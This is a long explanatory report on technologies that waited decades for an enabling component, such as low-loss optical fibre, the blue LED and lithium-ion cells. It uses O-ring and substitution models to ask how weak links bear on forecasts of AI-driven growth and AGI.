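# Technologies held back for decades by missing enabling components, and how to tell when a component is near

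## What it means for a technology to wait for a component

Some technologies work in principle long before they are much use to anyone, because one component is not yet good enough. One example is optical fibre, the glass strand that now carries most long-distance telephone and internet traffic as light. In 1930 Heinrich Lamm, a medical student in Munich, reported sending the image of a lamp filament through a short bundle of fibres, according to science writer Jeff Hecht's short history in the *Fiber Optics Technician's Handbook*. American telephone companies began building national fibre networks only in the early 1980s. For most of the time between, the glass lost so much light that a signal faded within metres. The invention of the laser in 1960 gave engineers a good light source and a strong reason to want fibre, but the fibre still could not carry a telephone call over any useful distance.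 That changed after 1970, when a small group at Corning Glass Works, an American manufacturer, made a far clearer fibre.

In this report, dormancy means the period between a working demonstration of a technology and its first wide use. An enabling component is a material, device, method or input that a technology needs to work well enough to be useful.

Whether a technology is missing a component depends on what it will be used for. By 1960, Hecht notes, the better optical fibres lost about one decibel of light per metre. Every ten decibels of loss cuts the light to a tenth, so a tenth of it remained after ten metres, which was plenty for a doctor looking into a stomach. Telephone engineers needed a loss of no more than 10 or 20 decibels per kilometre, which is 50 to 100 times lower. Fibre was therefore dormant in telephony while it was already selling in other markets. In 1969 Narinder Kapany,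 a pioneer of fibre imaging, estimated annual sales for military vision systems, endoscopes and similar products that add up to about $12 million, according to Laser Focus World's *Photonic Frontiers* (2015).

A complement makes another thing more valuable, as a laser does for optical fibre. An enabling component is a complement that a technology needs in order to do its job. Many complements are not enabling. The optical amplifier, which David Payne developed at the University of Southampton in the later 1980s, strengthens a signal without turning it into electricity and back. It made long cables much more valuable, but fibre had already carried telephone calls for about a decade without it. Calling a component missing therefore requires evidence that the technology cannot do the job without it, not just that the component would make the technology more valuable.

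### Four reasons an invention may lie unused

An invention can be delayed for reasons other than a missing component. Jason Crawford's *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (Roots of Progress) describes two conditions an invention must meet. It must be technically possible, which depends on scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques, and it must have a market at a price somebody can sell it for. Crawford measures the delay only from the point when both conditions are met, and expects some delay even then, since a person has to get the idea, find time and money for it, and work through the failures. For forecasting, it is convenient to group components, materials and manufacturing techniques together, because each is an input that somebody can name and look for. A wait then has four possible reasons: missing science, a missing input,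 the lack of a market, or the time inventors need once both conditions are met.

A technology may be held back because the science behind it is missing. In 1907, a silicon carbide crystal glowed yellow under a voltage. This was the first observation of the effect behind the light-emitting diode (LED), a semiconductor chip that emits light when current passes through it. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Physics recognizes research leading to high-brightness blue LEDs* (2014) reports that physicists explained the glow only decades later, using what they had learned from semiconductor research. Before that, nobody could have sensibly listed what an efficient LED needed.

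A technology may still lack a component after the science behind it is understood. Crawford's example is the aeroplane, which had to wait for the internal combustion engine. The glass in optical fibre is another such component. The chapters below are about this kind of wait.

A technology may also have to wait because it works but costs too much. At the end of the 1970s, a Japanese project called Hi-OVIS supplied 158 homes in Higashi Ikoma with video on demand through optical fibre. Laser Focus World reports that the users were happy and the children loved it. The project cost about $40 million, or about $250,000 a home, and fibre to the home remained rare for years afterwards.

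The last possibility, that nobody thought of it, is harder to establish than it sounds. Crawford was surprised that navies did not use flag-based messaging systems until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and navies badly needed to communicate. An essay by the historian Anton Howes changed Crawford's mind. A sailor cannot make out the details of a distant flag without a telescope, so the wait began only once ships carried telescopes. The lack of this component explains most of what had looked like a failure of imagination.

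The four categories overlap. Crawford lists the cheap steel girders that skyscrapers needed under materials, but price would be as good a heading, because a component can exist for years and still be too expensive for the technology that needs it. One reader of Crawford's essay also objected that social context could explain any delay, which would make the model hard to falsify. That is a fair criticism of explanations after the fact, but it has less force against a forecast that names a component and the level it must reach, because events can prove such a forecast wrong.

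### Five cases and their dates

Most of the evidence in later chapters comes from the five technologies below. Several of the dates depend on what a historian counts.

| Technology | First working demonstration | Component said to be missing | Component reaches a useful level | First wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre, for telephony | 1930 (an image, over a short distance) | Very clear glass fibre | 1970 in the laboratory; 1972 in a sturdy form | Early 1980s, in national networks |
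| Blue LED | 1971 or 1972 | Good gallium nitride crystal, including a layer that conducts by positive charges | 1986 to 1993, in steps | Late 1990s, in signs, signals and small screens |
| Lithium-ion battery | 1979, or the mid-1970s for cells with lithium metal | A safe electrode to replace lithium metal | About 1985 | Between the 1990s and 2006, in portable electronics |
| Electric car | 1880s; cruder vehicles in the 1830s | A light, cheap battery | 2010s, by degrees | About 1900 in some cities; again around 2020 |
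| Fuel cell, for cars | 1838–39 (the cell, not the car) | A cheap, lasting catalyst and membrane | 1960s for spacecraft; disputed for cars | None yet in cars |

Optical fibre shows how much the length of a wait depends on the starting point. Hecht, in *Birth of Fiber-Optic Imaging and Endoscopes*, traces the guiding of light to 1842, when the Swiss physicist Daniel Colladon described the effect, which he demonstrated by lighting up a jet of water. Lamm's bundle came in 1930. The engineers Charles Kao and George Hockham published the case for fibre as a telephone line in 1966. If the end point is late 1982, when the American carrier MCI chose the modern type of fibre for its national network, the wait lasted 140, 52 or 16 years. The table uses 1930 because Lamm had a device made of fibres that carried something, though badly.

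The year in which the glass became good enough is also debatable. Corning's fibre of August 1970 met Kao's target but was fragile. Peter Schultz, one of its makers, regarded the 1972 fibre as the real breakthrough because it did not break, according to Hecht in *The Breakthrough Birth of Low-Loss Fiber Optics* (2020). Crawford's standard, that an invention must be reliable enough for practical use, also favours 1972.

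Sources disagree on when telephone service over optical fiber began. *Sand from Centuries Past* (Kao, 2009) dates the first-generation system to 1976. Laser Focus World reports live calls in Long Beach, California, on 22 April 1977 and in Chicago on 11 May, while a timeline from the Fiber Optic Association (FOA) puts Chicago first, in April, and Long Beach three weeks later. All of these were small installations, and a difference of a year does not affect the argument.

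The dispute over the blue LED is partly about credit. By the late 1960s, manufacturers in several countries were making red and green LEDs but not blue ones, according to the Nobel committee's scientific background to the 2014 prize. *A modern perspective on the history of semiconductor nitride blue light sources* dates the first reported blue LEDs to 1971. Physics Today gives 1972 for the blue-violet device that Herbert Maruska, of the American electronics company RCA, made with magnesium-doped gallium nitride. That device was inefficient and lacked the internal junction that defines a modern LED, so some would not call it the first blue LED. After the 2014 prize went to three later researchers, a Wall Street Journal opinion article argued for RCA's claim to credit, as described in Physics Today's *Wall Street Journal op-ed disputes physics Nobel achievement's provenance*.

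The commercial date is firmer. The Japanese company Nichia released the first bright blue LED in 1993, according to SHMJ's *World First Commercial Blue LED (Nichia)*. Buildings' *LED innovations transform SSL market prospects over two decades* puts the world market for high-brightness LEDs at $820 million in 1999, after growth of 62% a year since 1995. That total includes bright red and yellow LEDs, so it overstates the market for blue ones.

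Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, date wide use from the year when the number of units in use first reaches 20% of its peak. For lithium-ion batteries in consumer products, they give 1979 for the invention, 1991 for the first sale and 2006 for wide use. Where the number in use was still growing, they took the latest count as the peak. This makes wide use seem to arrive early, because if the number of batteries in use later doubled, the 20% mark would move to a later year. The rule can also seem strict. LEDs made up only 0.6% of the light bulbs in British homes in 2016, so Gross and colleagues did not count LED lighting as widespread, even though blue and white LEDs had long been ordinary in signs and telephones.

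The last two rows of the table fit the definition of dormancy poorly, and their dates are more approximate. Electric cars sold in respectable numbers around 1900 before losing the market to petrol cars, so most of their dormancy came after they had already been in use. William Grove and Christian Schönbein are both credited with inventing the fuel cell, which produces electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. Spacecraft have used fuel cells since the 1960s, but in cars the technology is still dormant.

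### The selection problem

Gross and colleagues studied 13 technologies and found a median of 32 years from invention to wide use, with a range from 20 years for the liquid-crystal television to 69 for the car. All 13 succeeded, so the median isn't a reliable estimate of how long a technology that is dormant now will wait. They say they left out failures partly because good data on successes are easier to find.

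Most of the historical record has the same gap. In the chapter *Invention* of *The Shock of the Old*, David Edgerton complains that historians have written up only some of the technologies that later succeeded. Most inventions fail, and people forget them. He notes that owners have kept 10% or less of patents in force for the full term. This figure is only a rough guide to how much disappears, since many patents cover things that never worked and others lapse for ordinary commercial reasons.

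Suppose engineers demonstrate 100 technologies, each missing one component. The component arrives for 20 of them, after a median wait of 32 years, and never arrives for the other 80. A historian who studies only the 20 successes will report a median wait of 32 years, and would report the same figure if 95 had succeeded with the same spread of waits. The chance that a newly demonstrated technology comes into wide use within *t* years is *p* × *F(t)*, where *p* is the chance that the component ever arrives and *F(t)* is the share of successful waits that end within *t* years. At 32 years *F* is one half, so the chance is 10% if 20 of the 100 succeed and 47.5% if 95 do. Histories of successful inventions can therefore help estimate *F*, but they contain almost no information about *p*.

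They may distort *F* as well. Gross and colleagues observe that newer products seem to have spread faster, but warn that only a larger sample could confirm the trend. Some of the trend may come from the date of the study. A 2018 study could count a 1988 invention as a success only if it had spread within 30 years, so it would leave out slower inventions from the same year.

Hindsight also makes the missing component look more obvious than it was. In the mid-1960s most of the telecommunications industry expected its future to be hollow pipes carrying very short radio waves, and the developers thought they mainly lacked a good repeater to boost the signal. If the industry had adopted the pipes, the repeater might now appear in tables like the one above. Waits that never ended need a separate comparison, alongside the record of past forecasts.

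### Why the comparison matters for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work. Some writers define it instead by the economic value of what a system can do, others by how well it handles tasks unlike any it has seen before. The choice of definition can determine whether AGI seems distant, close or already achieved.

Researchers also disagree about whether AGI lacks a component. One candidate is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from new experience after training, without losing earlier abilities. If this or another component is missing and nothing can substitute for it, steady progress in everything else may not bring AGI, much as better lasers alone could not push a telephone call through a kilometre of cloudy glass. The O-ring model expresses this idea mathematically by multiplying the qualities of the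 components together. If nothing is missing, the general trend in AI capabilities is a reasonable guide to when AGI will come. Two people who accept all the same measurements of recent progress can therefore expect AGI decades apart because they disagree about whether a component is missing.

The analogy with AGI is loose because dormancy begins with a working demonstration, and people who define AGI differently will not agree on what would count as one. Still, the early use of fibre is a closer parallel than it may seem. AI systems are already widely used for many kinds of work, as fibre was in endoscopes, and people dispute whether the full range of cognitive work requires something these systems lack.

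### The questions to ask

The chapters below use eight questions to examine a technology that seems to be waiting for a component. The questions come from the five cases and from research on bottlenecks, and are not an established method. Their fit with the cases is unsurprising, because the cases helped suggest them.

1. Which component limits the whole?
2. What measured level must that component reach? Optical fibre is the example.
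3. Is reaching it hard, or do the laws of physics rule it out? The blue LED looked hopeless to most of the people who had tried to make one.
4. Is a second component missing behind the first, as with the lithium-ion battery?
5. How good is the rival technology, and how fast is it improving? This mattered more than anything else for the electric car.
6. Is a component missing at all, or is the technology getting better by degrees?
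7. Is the rest of the system ready? The fuel cell needs hydrogen, and places to buy it.
8. How often have people who named a missing component in advance turned out to be right?

Neural networks, whose own long wait within AI is over, then provide a trial of the questions before they go to AGI.

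## Find the component that limits the whole

Engineers often discover which component limits a machine by improving a different one. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described several such cases in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). Around 1900, high-speed steel allowed cutting tools to work much faster without losing their edge. Existing machine tools could not take the strain, so manufacturers had to give them heavier frames and stronger drives before factories got the full benefit of the steel. Rosenberg thought such bottlenecks strongly influence what inventors work on, because each is a definite problem with an obvious reward for solving it.

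In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, the historian Thomas Hughes called the same thing a reverse salient, a military term for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. Thomas Edison's direct-current systems had one because they distributed power at low voltage, which took so much copper that supplying customers more than about a mile from the generator was unprofitable. Edison's three-wire circuit reduced the copper needed but did not solve the distance problem. Alternating current, a rival system, solved it by using transformers to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for the customer. Hughes concluded that when engineers cannot correct a reverse salient within a system, the answer may be a new, competing system.

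Rosenberg and Hughes mostly studied technologies already in use, where a lagging part shows up in everyday operation. The limiting part of a dormant technology is harder to identify, because nobody is running the technology at scale and several parts may be poor at once. A simple economic model helps someone who can afford only one research programme judge which part matters most.

### The O-ring model

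On 28 January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in the cold. Collins (2013) points out in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* that the rest of the shuttle's thousands of components were in order. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) considers processes in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product.

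Suppose a product depends on *n* components. Component *i* works with probability *q*ᵢ, the components fail independently, and one failure makes the product worthless. The chance that everything works is then the product of the separate chances, so the expected output is

*Y* = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where *B* is the value of a product with no faults. The same formula applies if *q*ᵢ is the share of the product's value that survives the imperfections of component *i*. The multiplication itself is older than its name. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, find it in a 1957 paper on research productivity by William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor.

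If ten components each have a quality of 0.99 and *B* is 1, output is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.904. If one component's quality is only 0.5, output drops to 0.457. Raising that component to 0.99 nearly doubles output, while raising one of the others from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.9%. Making all nine good components perfect would raise output only to 0.5.

The weak component matters most in this model because it has the most room to improve. A 1% improvement in any component raises output by 1%, but quality cannot exceed 1, so improving component *i* can multiply output by at most 1/*q*ᵢ. That limit is 2 for the component at 0.5 and about 1.01 for one at 0.99. To find what limits a dormant technology, one can estimate how much better the whole would be if each component in turn were perfect and the others stayed as they are now. The component with the largest gain is the limiting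 one, though this test does not show whether anyone can improve it.

A weak component also reduces the benefit of improving the others. In the example, an extra 0.01 of quality in a good component adds 0.009 to output when the rest are good, but only half that when one of them is at 0.5. Kremer reached the related conclusion that firms will tend to put their most reliable workers together. Low spending on a dormant technology's other components is therefore poor evidence that they are difficult, since the reason may be that nobody can profit from them yet.

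Using more of a poor component also cannot make up for its low quality. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* lists as one of the model's crucial assumptions that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. Optical fibre met the same condition, because a thousand cloudy fibres side by side lose the same fraction of their light as one.

### When one component can make up for another

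Many products are more forgiving than a space shuttle. A dim screen makes a telephone worse without ruining it, and a bigger battery can partly make up for a wasteful chip. Economists describe such cases with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (*a*₁*x*₁^ρ + *a*₂*x*₂^ρ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Each *x* is the amount or quality of one input, and the weights *a* add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Output equals the worst input when σ is zero, and the inputs add up when σ is infinite.

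In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used an elasticity below one to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. He argued that under this condition, a problem at one point in a chain of production, such as an unreliable power supply, can sharply reduce final output.

When σ is one half, ρ is −1. Suppose ten inputs each have a weight of 0.1 and a level of 1, so output is 1. If nine of them become infinitely good, their terms fall to zero and only the tenth remains, so output rises only to 1/0.1, or 10. Similarly, if nine steps of a job with ten one-hour steps become instantaneous, the job still takes an hour. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

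The result depends heavily on σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a general formula for the gain when inputs that make up a share *s* of total cost become infinitely good and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The second column of the table applies this formula to nine inputs out of ten, and the other two columns follow from the CES function.

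| Elasticity of substitution | Output if nine of ten inputs become infinitely good | Output if one input falls to 1% of its level | Output if one input is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | Infinite | 0.83 | 0.81 |

If the elasticity of substitution between inputs is one or less, a technology that entirely lacks one input produces nothing. If it is above one, other inputs can make up for the missing one, so searching for a missing component is much less useful, and the best inputs matter more than the worst. An earlier version of Jones's paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, called this the superstar effect and applied it to consumer goods, which can often replace one another.

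The O-ring formula multiplies its inputs together, as in the case where the elasticity is one. A good enough input could therefore make up for any weakness in the others if the formula did not cap quality at 1. It therefore matters whether a real component can perform beyond its specification, and how much that would help. The light reaching the end of a fibre is the laser's output multiplied by the fraction that the glass lets through, so a stronger laser can in principle make up for poor glass. But the better fibres of 1960 lost about a decibel per metre, so a laser ten times as powerful would have extended the range by only ten metres. To get as much light through a kilometre as through ten metres, the laser would have needed to be 10⁹⁹ times as powerful.

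Prices can help show which case applies. When a component gets much cheaper and buyers can easily substitute it for others, they buy so much more of it that its share of total spending rises. If its share falls, something else is probably limiting what they can do with it. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power became far cheaper. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones says that people now have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s on their desks but are not 100 million times more productive. This test is hard to apply to a dormant technology because it has no buyers yet, so the estimate has to come from engineering measurements, such as decibels per kilometre.

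### Why tightly connected designs improve slowly

Changing one part of a machine often means changing others, as with high-speed steel and the lathe, but so far we have treated each component as improving independently. *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) models how these dependencies affect the rate of progress.

In this model, a technology consists of components, each with a cost. An engineer picks a component at random and changes it, which also changes the costs of the components connected to it. The engineer keeps the change only if it lowers the total cost of that cluster. In the simplest case, every cluster has the same number of components, *d*.

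Suppose the engineer draws each new cost at random from zero to some maximum, with every value equally likely. Once a cluster's total cost has fallen to a low level *C*, the chance that new draws for its *d* components add up to less than *C* is proportional to *C*ᵈ. Halving the cost makes the next success 2ᵈ times rarer. Over many attempts *t*, cost falls in proportion to *t*^(−1/*d*). Halving the cost of a design takes twice as many total attempts if its components are all independent, 8 times as many if they form clusters of three, and 32 times as many if they form clusters of five.

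When clusters differ in size, a few components can hold back everything else. A component that engineers can change only as part of a large cluster improves slowly, and it accounts for a growing share of the total cost as the others get cheaper. With only a few such components, the model produces long periods of little progress followed by sudden large improvements. During the slow periods, the technology would look stuck from outside, although engineers were still trying changes at the usual rate.

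The model reproduces the general shape of many real cost curves, but so do other models, so this is fairly weak evidence for it. A stronger test would count the connections in many real designs and compare the predicted rates of improvement with the actual ones. If the model is right, a missing component that engineers can test and replace on its own is likely to arrive sooner than an equally difficult one that forces them to redesign the components around it.

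### Weak links in the economics of AI

Economists have recently used these models to estimate how much AI will speed up economic growth. Their results show how much can depend on the last few weak links. They don't show whether AI itself lacks a component, because they treat the economy as the whole and tasks as its components.

Jones and Tonetti first suppose that machines do all software work infinitely well. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and if σ were one half, GDP would rise by about 2%. They then suppose that AI does the same for all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. GDP rises by a little under a fifth at σ = 0.3, their preferred value, but more than triples at σ = 0.75. The calculation holds the output of all other work fixed, so it leaves out whatever the displaced workers would go on to do.

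The choice of 0.3 for σ is based on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values are upper limits on σ in the model, because the studies also capture businesses handing new tasks to machines. But the studies cover machines that could each do a limited range of work, so they may be a poor guide to a technology that can do most things.

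Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with automation and new ideas each producing more of the other. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite income means that growth in the model accelerates without limit, and is not a forecast.

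They run each simulation in three versions. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, people always have some work left, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. In the third, people keep 3% of tasks for good, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people themselves improve. With the historical rate of machine progress, the three versions look the same for about 75 years. Even perfect measurements of growth in the first decades would not show whether a permanent weak link lay ahead. The same problem arises with any technology that improves steadily towards a goal it may be unable to reach.

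The historical results are less certain than the algebra, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. On those estimates, machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation actually happened half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulations have also changed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives faster growth in the computer-industry case than before, reaching 13% by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

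*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops, one in which several research sectors make each other more productive and another in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces unlimited growth within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of tasks advances fast enough.

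This is less of a contradiction than it looks. In Jones and Tonetti's work, growth also explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links, and Jones writes that a large acceleration requires automating the vast majority of them. The main disagreement is about how quickly that will happen. A low elasticity cannot settle this, because it determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output, not how long people will keep doing them.

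In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens after the weak links are gone. His argument depends on his definition of a bottleneck, which Bara (2025) restates in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. A task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any human task given enough computing power. As computing power grows, machines therefore take over every bottleneck, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

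Bara changes one assumption. If at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, labour can keep a fixed share of income. If the task is merely expensive to automate, automation is only delayed. In Bara's example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work, and the supply grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the mental work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. This gap of about 80 years depends on the growth rate as much as on the difficulty of the task. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years.

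### Chains of tasks inside a firm

The economy-wide models usually treat tasks as separate items. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a sequence. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI might do the middle three steps in one run, with the data scientist checking only the draft. The advantage is that one check covers all three steps. But the run succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, as in the O-ring model.

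A made-up example shows why this can produce sudden changes. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes for each of three steps, and 20 minutes to check the AI's work however many steps it covers. If a run fails, the AI starts again and the person checks again. The AI's own time is not counted. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*, the expected checking time for all three steps is 20/*q*³ minutes, compared with 60 minutes to do them by hand. Giving the AI just one step never saves time. At *q* = 0.69, giving it all three takes 61 minutes, so the AI could improve from 0.3 to 0.69 without changing how anybody works. At 0.70 it takes 58 minutes, and a sensible firm hands over all three steps at once.

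Demirer and colleagues find similar patterns in data on which tasks people give to AI. Steps done by AI tend to come next to each other. The same kind of step is more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also does the neighbouring steps. Firms hand over fewer of the steps suited to AI when those steps are scattered. The team used a language model to put many of the tasks in order, but its orderings largely agreed with records of real business processes. The findings are correlations, so something else that neighbouring steps share may explain part of the pattern.

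The example shows that adoption can be a misleading measure of a dormant technology's progress, because a component may be improving steadily while nobody uses the technology itself.

### How the diagnosis goes wrong

The limiting component depends on the intended use, as it did for doctors and telephone engineers working with the same glass. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe that the first widely used AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They argue that checking becomes the main limit for work that runs longer and matters more. Two people can therefore disagree about what limits AI because they have different jobs in mind.

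Identifying the limiting component also assumes a particular design. Low-voltage transmission limited Edison's system, but alternating current made that limit irrelevant without removing it. In general, it is much easier to support the claim that a design needs a better component than the claim that every way of doing the job needs one. A later chapter considers whether something could stand in for an ability that AI lacks.

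Fixing one limiting component exposes the next. In Rosenberg's example from the English textile industry, the flying shuttle made weavers faster, so spinners could not keep up. Spinning machines then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, which encouraged the invention of the power loom. More than one missing component also held back the lithium-ion battery.

The next weak link can be very hard to see in advance. If the whole is only as good as its worst part, improving the second-worst part has no effect until somebody fixes the worst, so testing the complete device will not reveal that the second-worst part is also a problem. Under the O-ring formula, improving any component raises output, but the result can still mislead. With eight components at 0.99, one at 0.5 and one at 0.2, output is 0.09. A team that knows only about the component at 0.5 can raise it to 0.99, double the output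 to 0.18, and still have a device that nobody wants. Anyone who has identified a missing component should therefore assume that it has arrived in perfect form and work out what would stop the technology next.

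## Set a target figure: optical fibre

Once engineers know which component limits a technology, they can ask how good it has to be. A measurable target shows the size of the gap and lets anyone check later whether it has closed. In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, engineers at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories (STL) in England, proposed that the glass in optical fibre should lose no more than about 20 decibels per kilometre. They also explained why they thought glass could meet this target.

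### The decibel

A loss in decibels (dB) is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of input power to output power. If glass loses *α* decibels per kilometre, the fraction of light left after *L* kilometres is 10^(−*αL*/10). Losses in decibels add along a route. At 20 dB/km, 1% of the light remains after one kilometre and 0.01% after two.

| Loss (dB/km) | Where the figure comes from | Light left after 1 km | Distance at which 1% is left |
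|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Good glass on sale in 1966 | One part in 10¹⁰⁰ | 20 m |
| 200 | Kao's later figure for the clearest glass of the time | One part in 10²⁰ | 100 m |
| 20 | The 1966 target | 1% | 1 km |
| 4 | Corning's fibre of 1972 | 40% | 5 km |
| 0.2 | The best fibre of the late 1970s | 95% | 100 km |
| 0.14 | The record for solid silica | 97% | About 140 km |
| 0.032 | The hollow-core record of September 2026 | 99% | About 600 km |

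Cutting the loss from 1,000 to 20 dB/km is a 50-fold improvement. Donald Keck describes the same step in *Through a Glass Brightly* as a factor of 10⁹⁸, the increase in light arriving after a kilometre. Both numbers are correct, but the 50-fold figure is a better guide to the work involved, because an impurity adds decibels in proportion to its concentration. A chemist who removed 98% of whatever was absorbing the light would have reached the target.

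### The rivals of the 1960s

In 1927, three years before Lamm built one, C. W. Hansell of RCA filed a patent on fibre bundles for carrying images. According to Hecht's *The Remarkable Fiber Optic Vision Of Charles Kao*, nobody followed up this work until the 1950s, when makers began to clad each fibre in a second glass that kept light from leaking out. Imaging bundles were a few metres long at most, so their makers had no reason to find out how transparent glass could be made.

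Most of the telephone industry favoured millimetre waveguides, hollow pipes for radio waves, over fibre. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, eventually cut their loss to 0.5 dB/km, with room for 476,000 voice channels, as Petrovich, Fokoua and colleagues note in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* (2025). But installers had to lay the pipes in long, gentle curves, like railway track. AT&T had open country, and regulators guaranteed it a profit. STL's managers thought the pipes would never pay in crowded Britain, so they closed their waveguide project and moved Kao to optical work.

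Other groups tried sending light down hollow pipes. Charles Eaglesfield of STL calculated that a one-inch tube silvered on the inside would lose only 1.6 dB/km, but in experiments the loss was more than 125 dB/km. Bell Laboratories tried a line of lenses to keep refocusing the beam. When Kao's team repeated the experiment, the beam wandered off the lenses even on still nights. Bell then tried lenses made of flowing gas, which proved too hard to insulate. The silvered tube is a warning about target figures, since the calculated loss was too low by a factor of nearly 80.

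### The reasoning of the 1966 paper

Kao and Hockham published their case in July 1966 as *Dielectric-fibre surface waveguides for optical frequencies*. They had in mind cables carrying hundreds of calls between local exchanges about 10 kilometres apart.

The target of 20 dB/km makes sense only for a cable with repeaters. According to the press release *STL Develops Techniques Aimed at Communication by Guided Light*, the fibre could carry 10 milliwatts. Over 10 kilometres the loss would be 200 decibels, and about one photon an hour would reach the far end. Kanamori (2021), in *Transmission Loss of Optical Fibers; Achievements in Half a Century*, explains that at 20 dB/km the repeaters could be about as far apart as on coaxial cable, the copper line already in use. The target was therefore based on the performance of coaxial cable, and would have been easier to meet if that cable had been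 worse.

Kao and Hockham next had to choose a shape for the fibre. They wanted light to travel in a single pattern, or mode, because a signal that spreads over several modes blurs. A bare glass fibre would do this only if it were thinner than 0.2 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which is too thin to handle. A core of about 4 microns would also work if its cladding had a refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows light, that was 1% lower. But this design sends the light through the core, so its success depends on how clear the core's glass is.

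Hockham then checked whether the glass was the only serious problem. Small irregularities caused large losses in millimetre waveguides, so he calculated their effect in a fibre and found it small. He tested the result on a larger scale by sending microwaves through copper tubes of varying diameter. According to the paper, bends with a radius of more than a millimetre would also cause almost no loss. This left the glass as the main obstacle.

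Transparent materials lose light in three ways. The glass itself absorbs some, mostly in the infrared, and impurities absorb some too. Light also scatters off tiny variations in density that freeze into the glass as it cools, an effect called Rayleigh scattering. A manufacturer can take out impurities but can't remove the other two losses without changing the material or the wavelength, so those two set the physical limit.

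Kao relied on glass experts for estimates of scattering. Aniuta Winter, in France, estimated it at less than 5 dB/km in quartz. Robert Maurer of Corning had published measurements in 1956 that implied about 1 dB/km at a wavelength of 1 micron. Kao consulted Harold Rawson at the University of Sheffield about impurities. Rawson's student Fiona Steele was studying iron, the strongest absorber, and Rawson told Kao that purification should bring absorption below 20 dB/km. The paper therefore forecast glass with a loss of about 20 dB/km at a wavelength of 0.6 microns, once manufacturers had cut its iron to one part per million. It called the material problem "difficult but not impossible to solve".

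The physical limit was about 1 dB/km, the target was 20, good glass was at about 1,000, and chemists knew what was causing most of the difference. The margin was narrower than these figures suggest, because Rayleigh scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. A loss of 1 dB/km at 1 micron becomes nearly 8 at the 0.6 microns named in the forecast, which is still below 20. Maurer's estimate of 1 dB/km has held up very well. Kanamori's example of a typical modern fibre loses 0.93 dB/km to scattering at 1 micron.

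### How clear was the best glass?

Sources differ on how much loss the best glass had at the start. The STL press release gives about 1,000 dB/km for the best material readily available, and Keck gives the same figure for the best optical glass in bulk. Chynoweth, a Bell Laboratories executive, puts some of the best optical glasses at several thousand dB/km. Kao said in his Nobel lecture that the most transparent glass of the time lost 200 dB/km.

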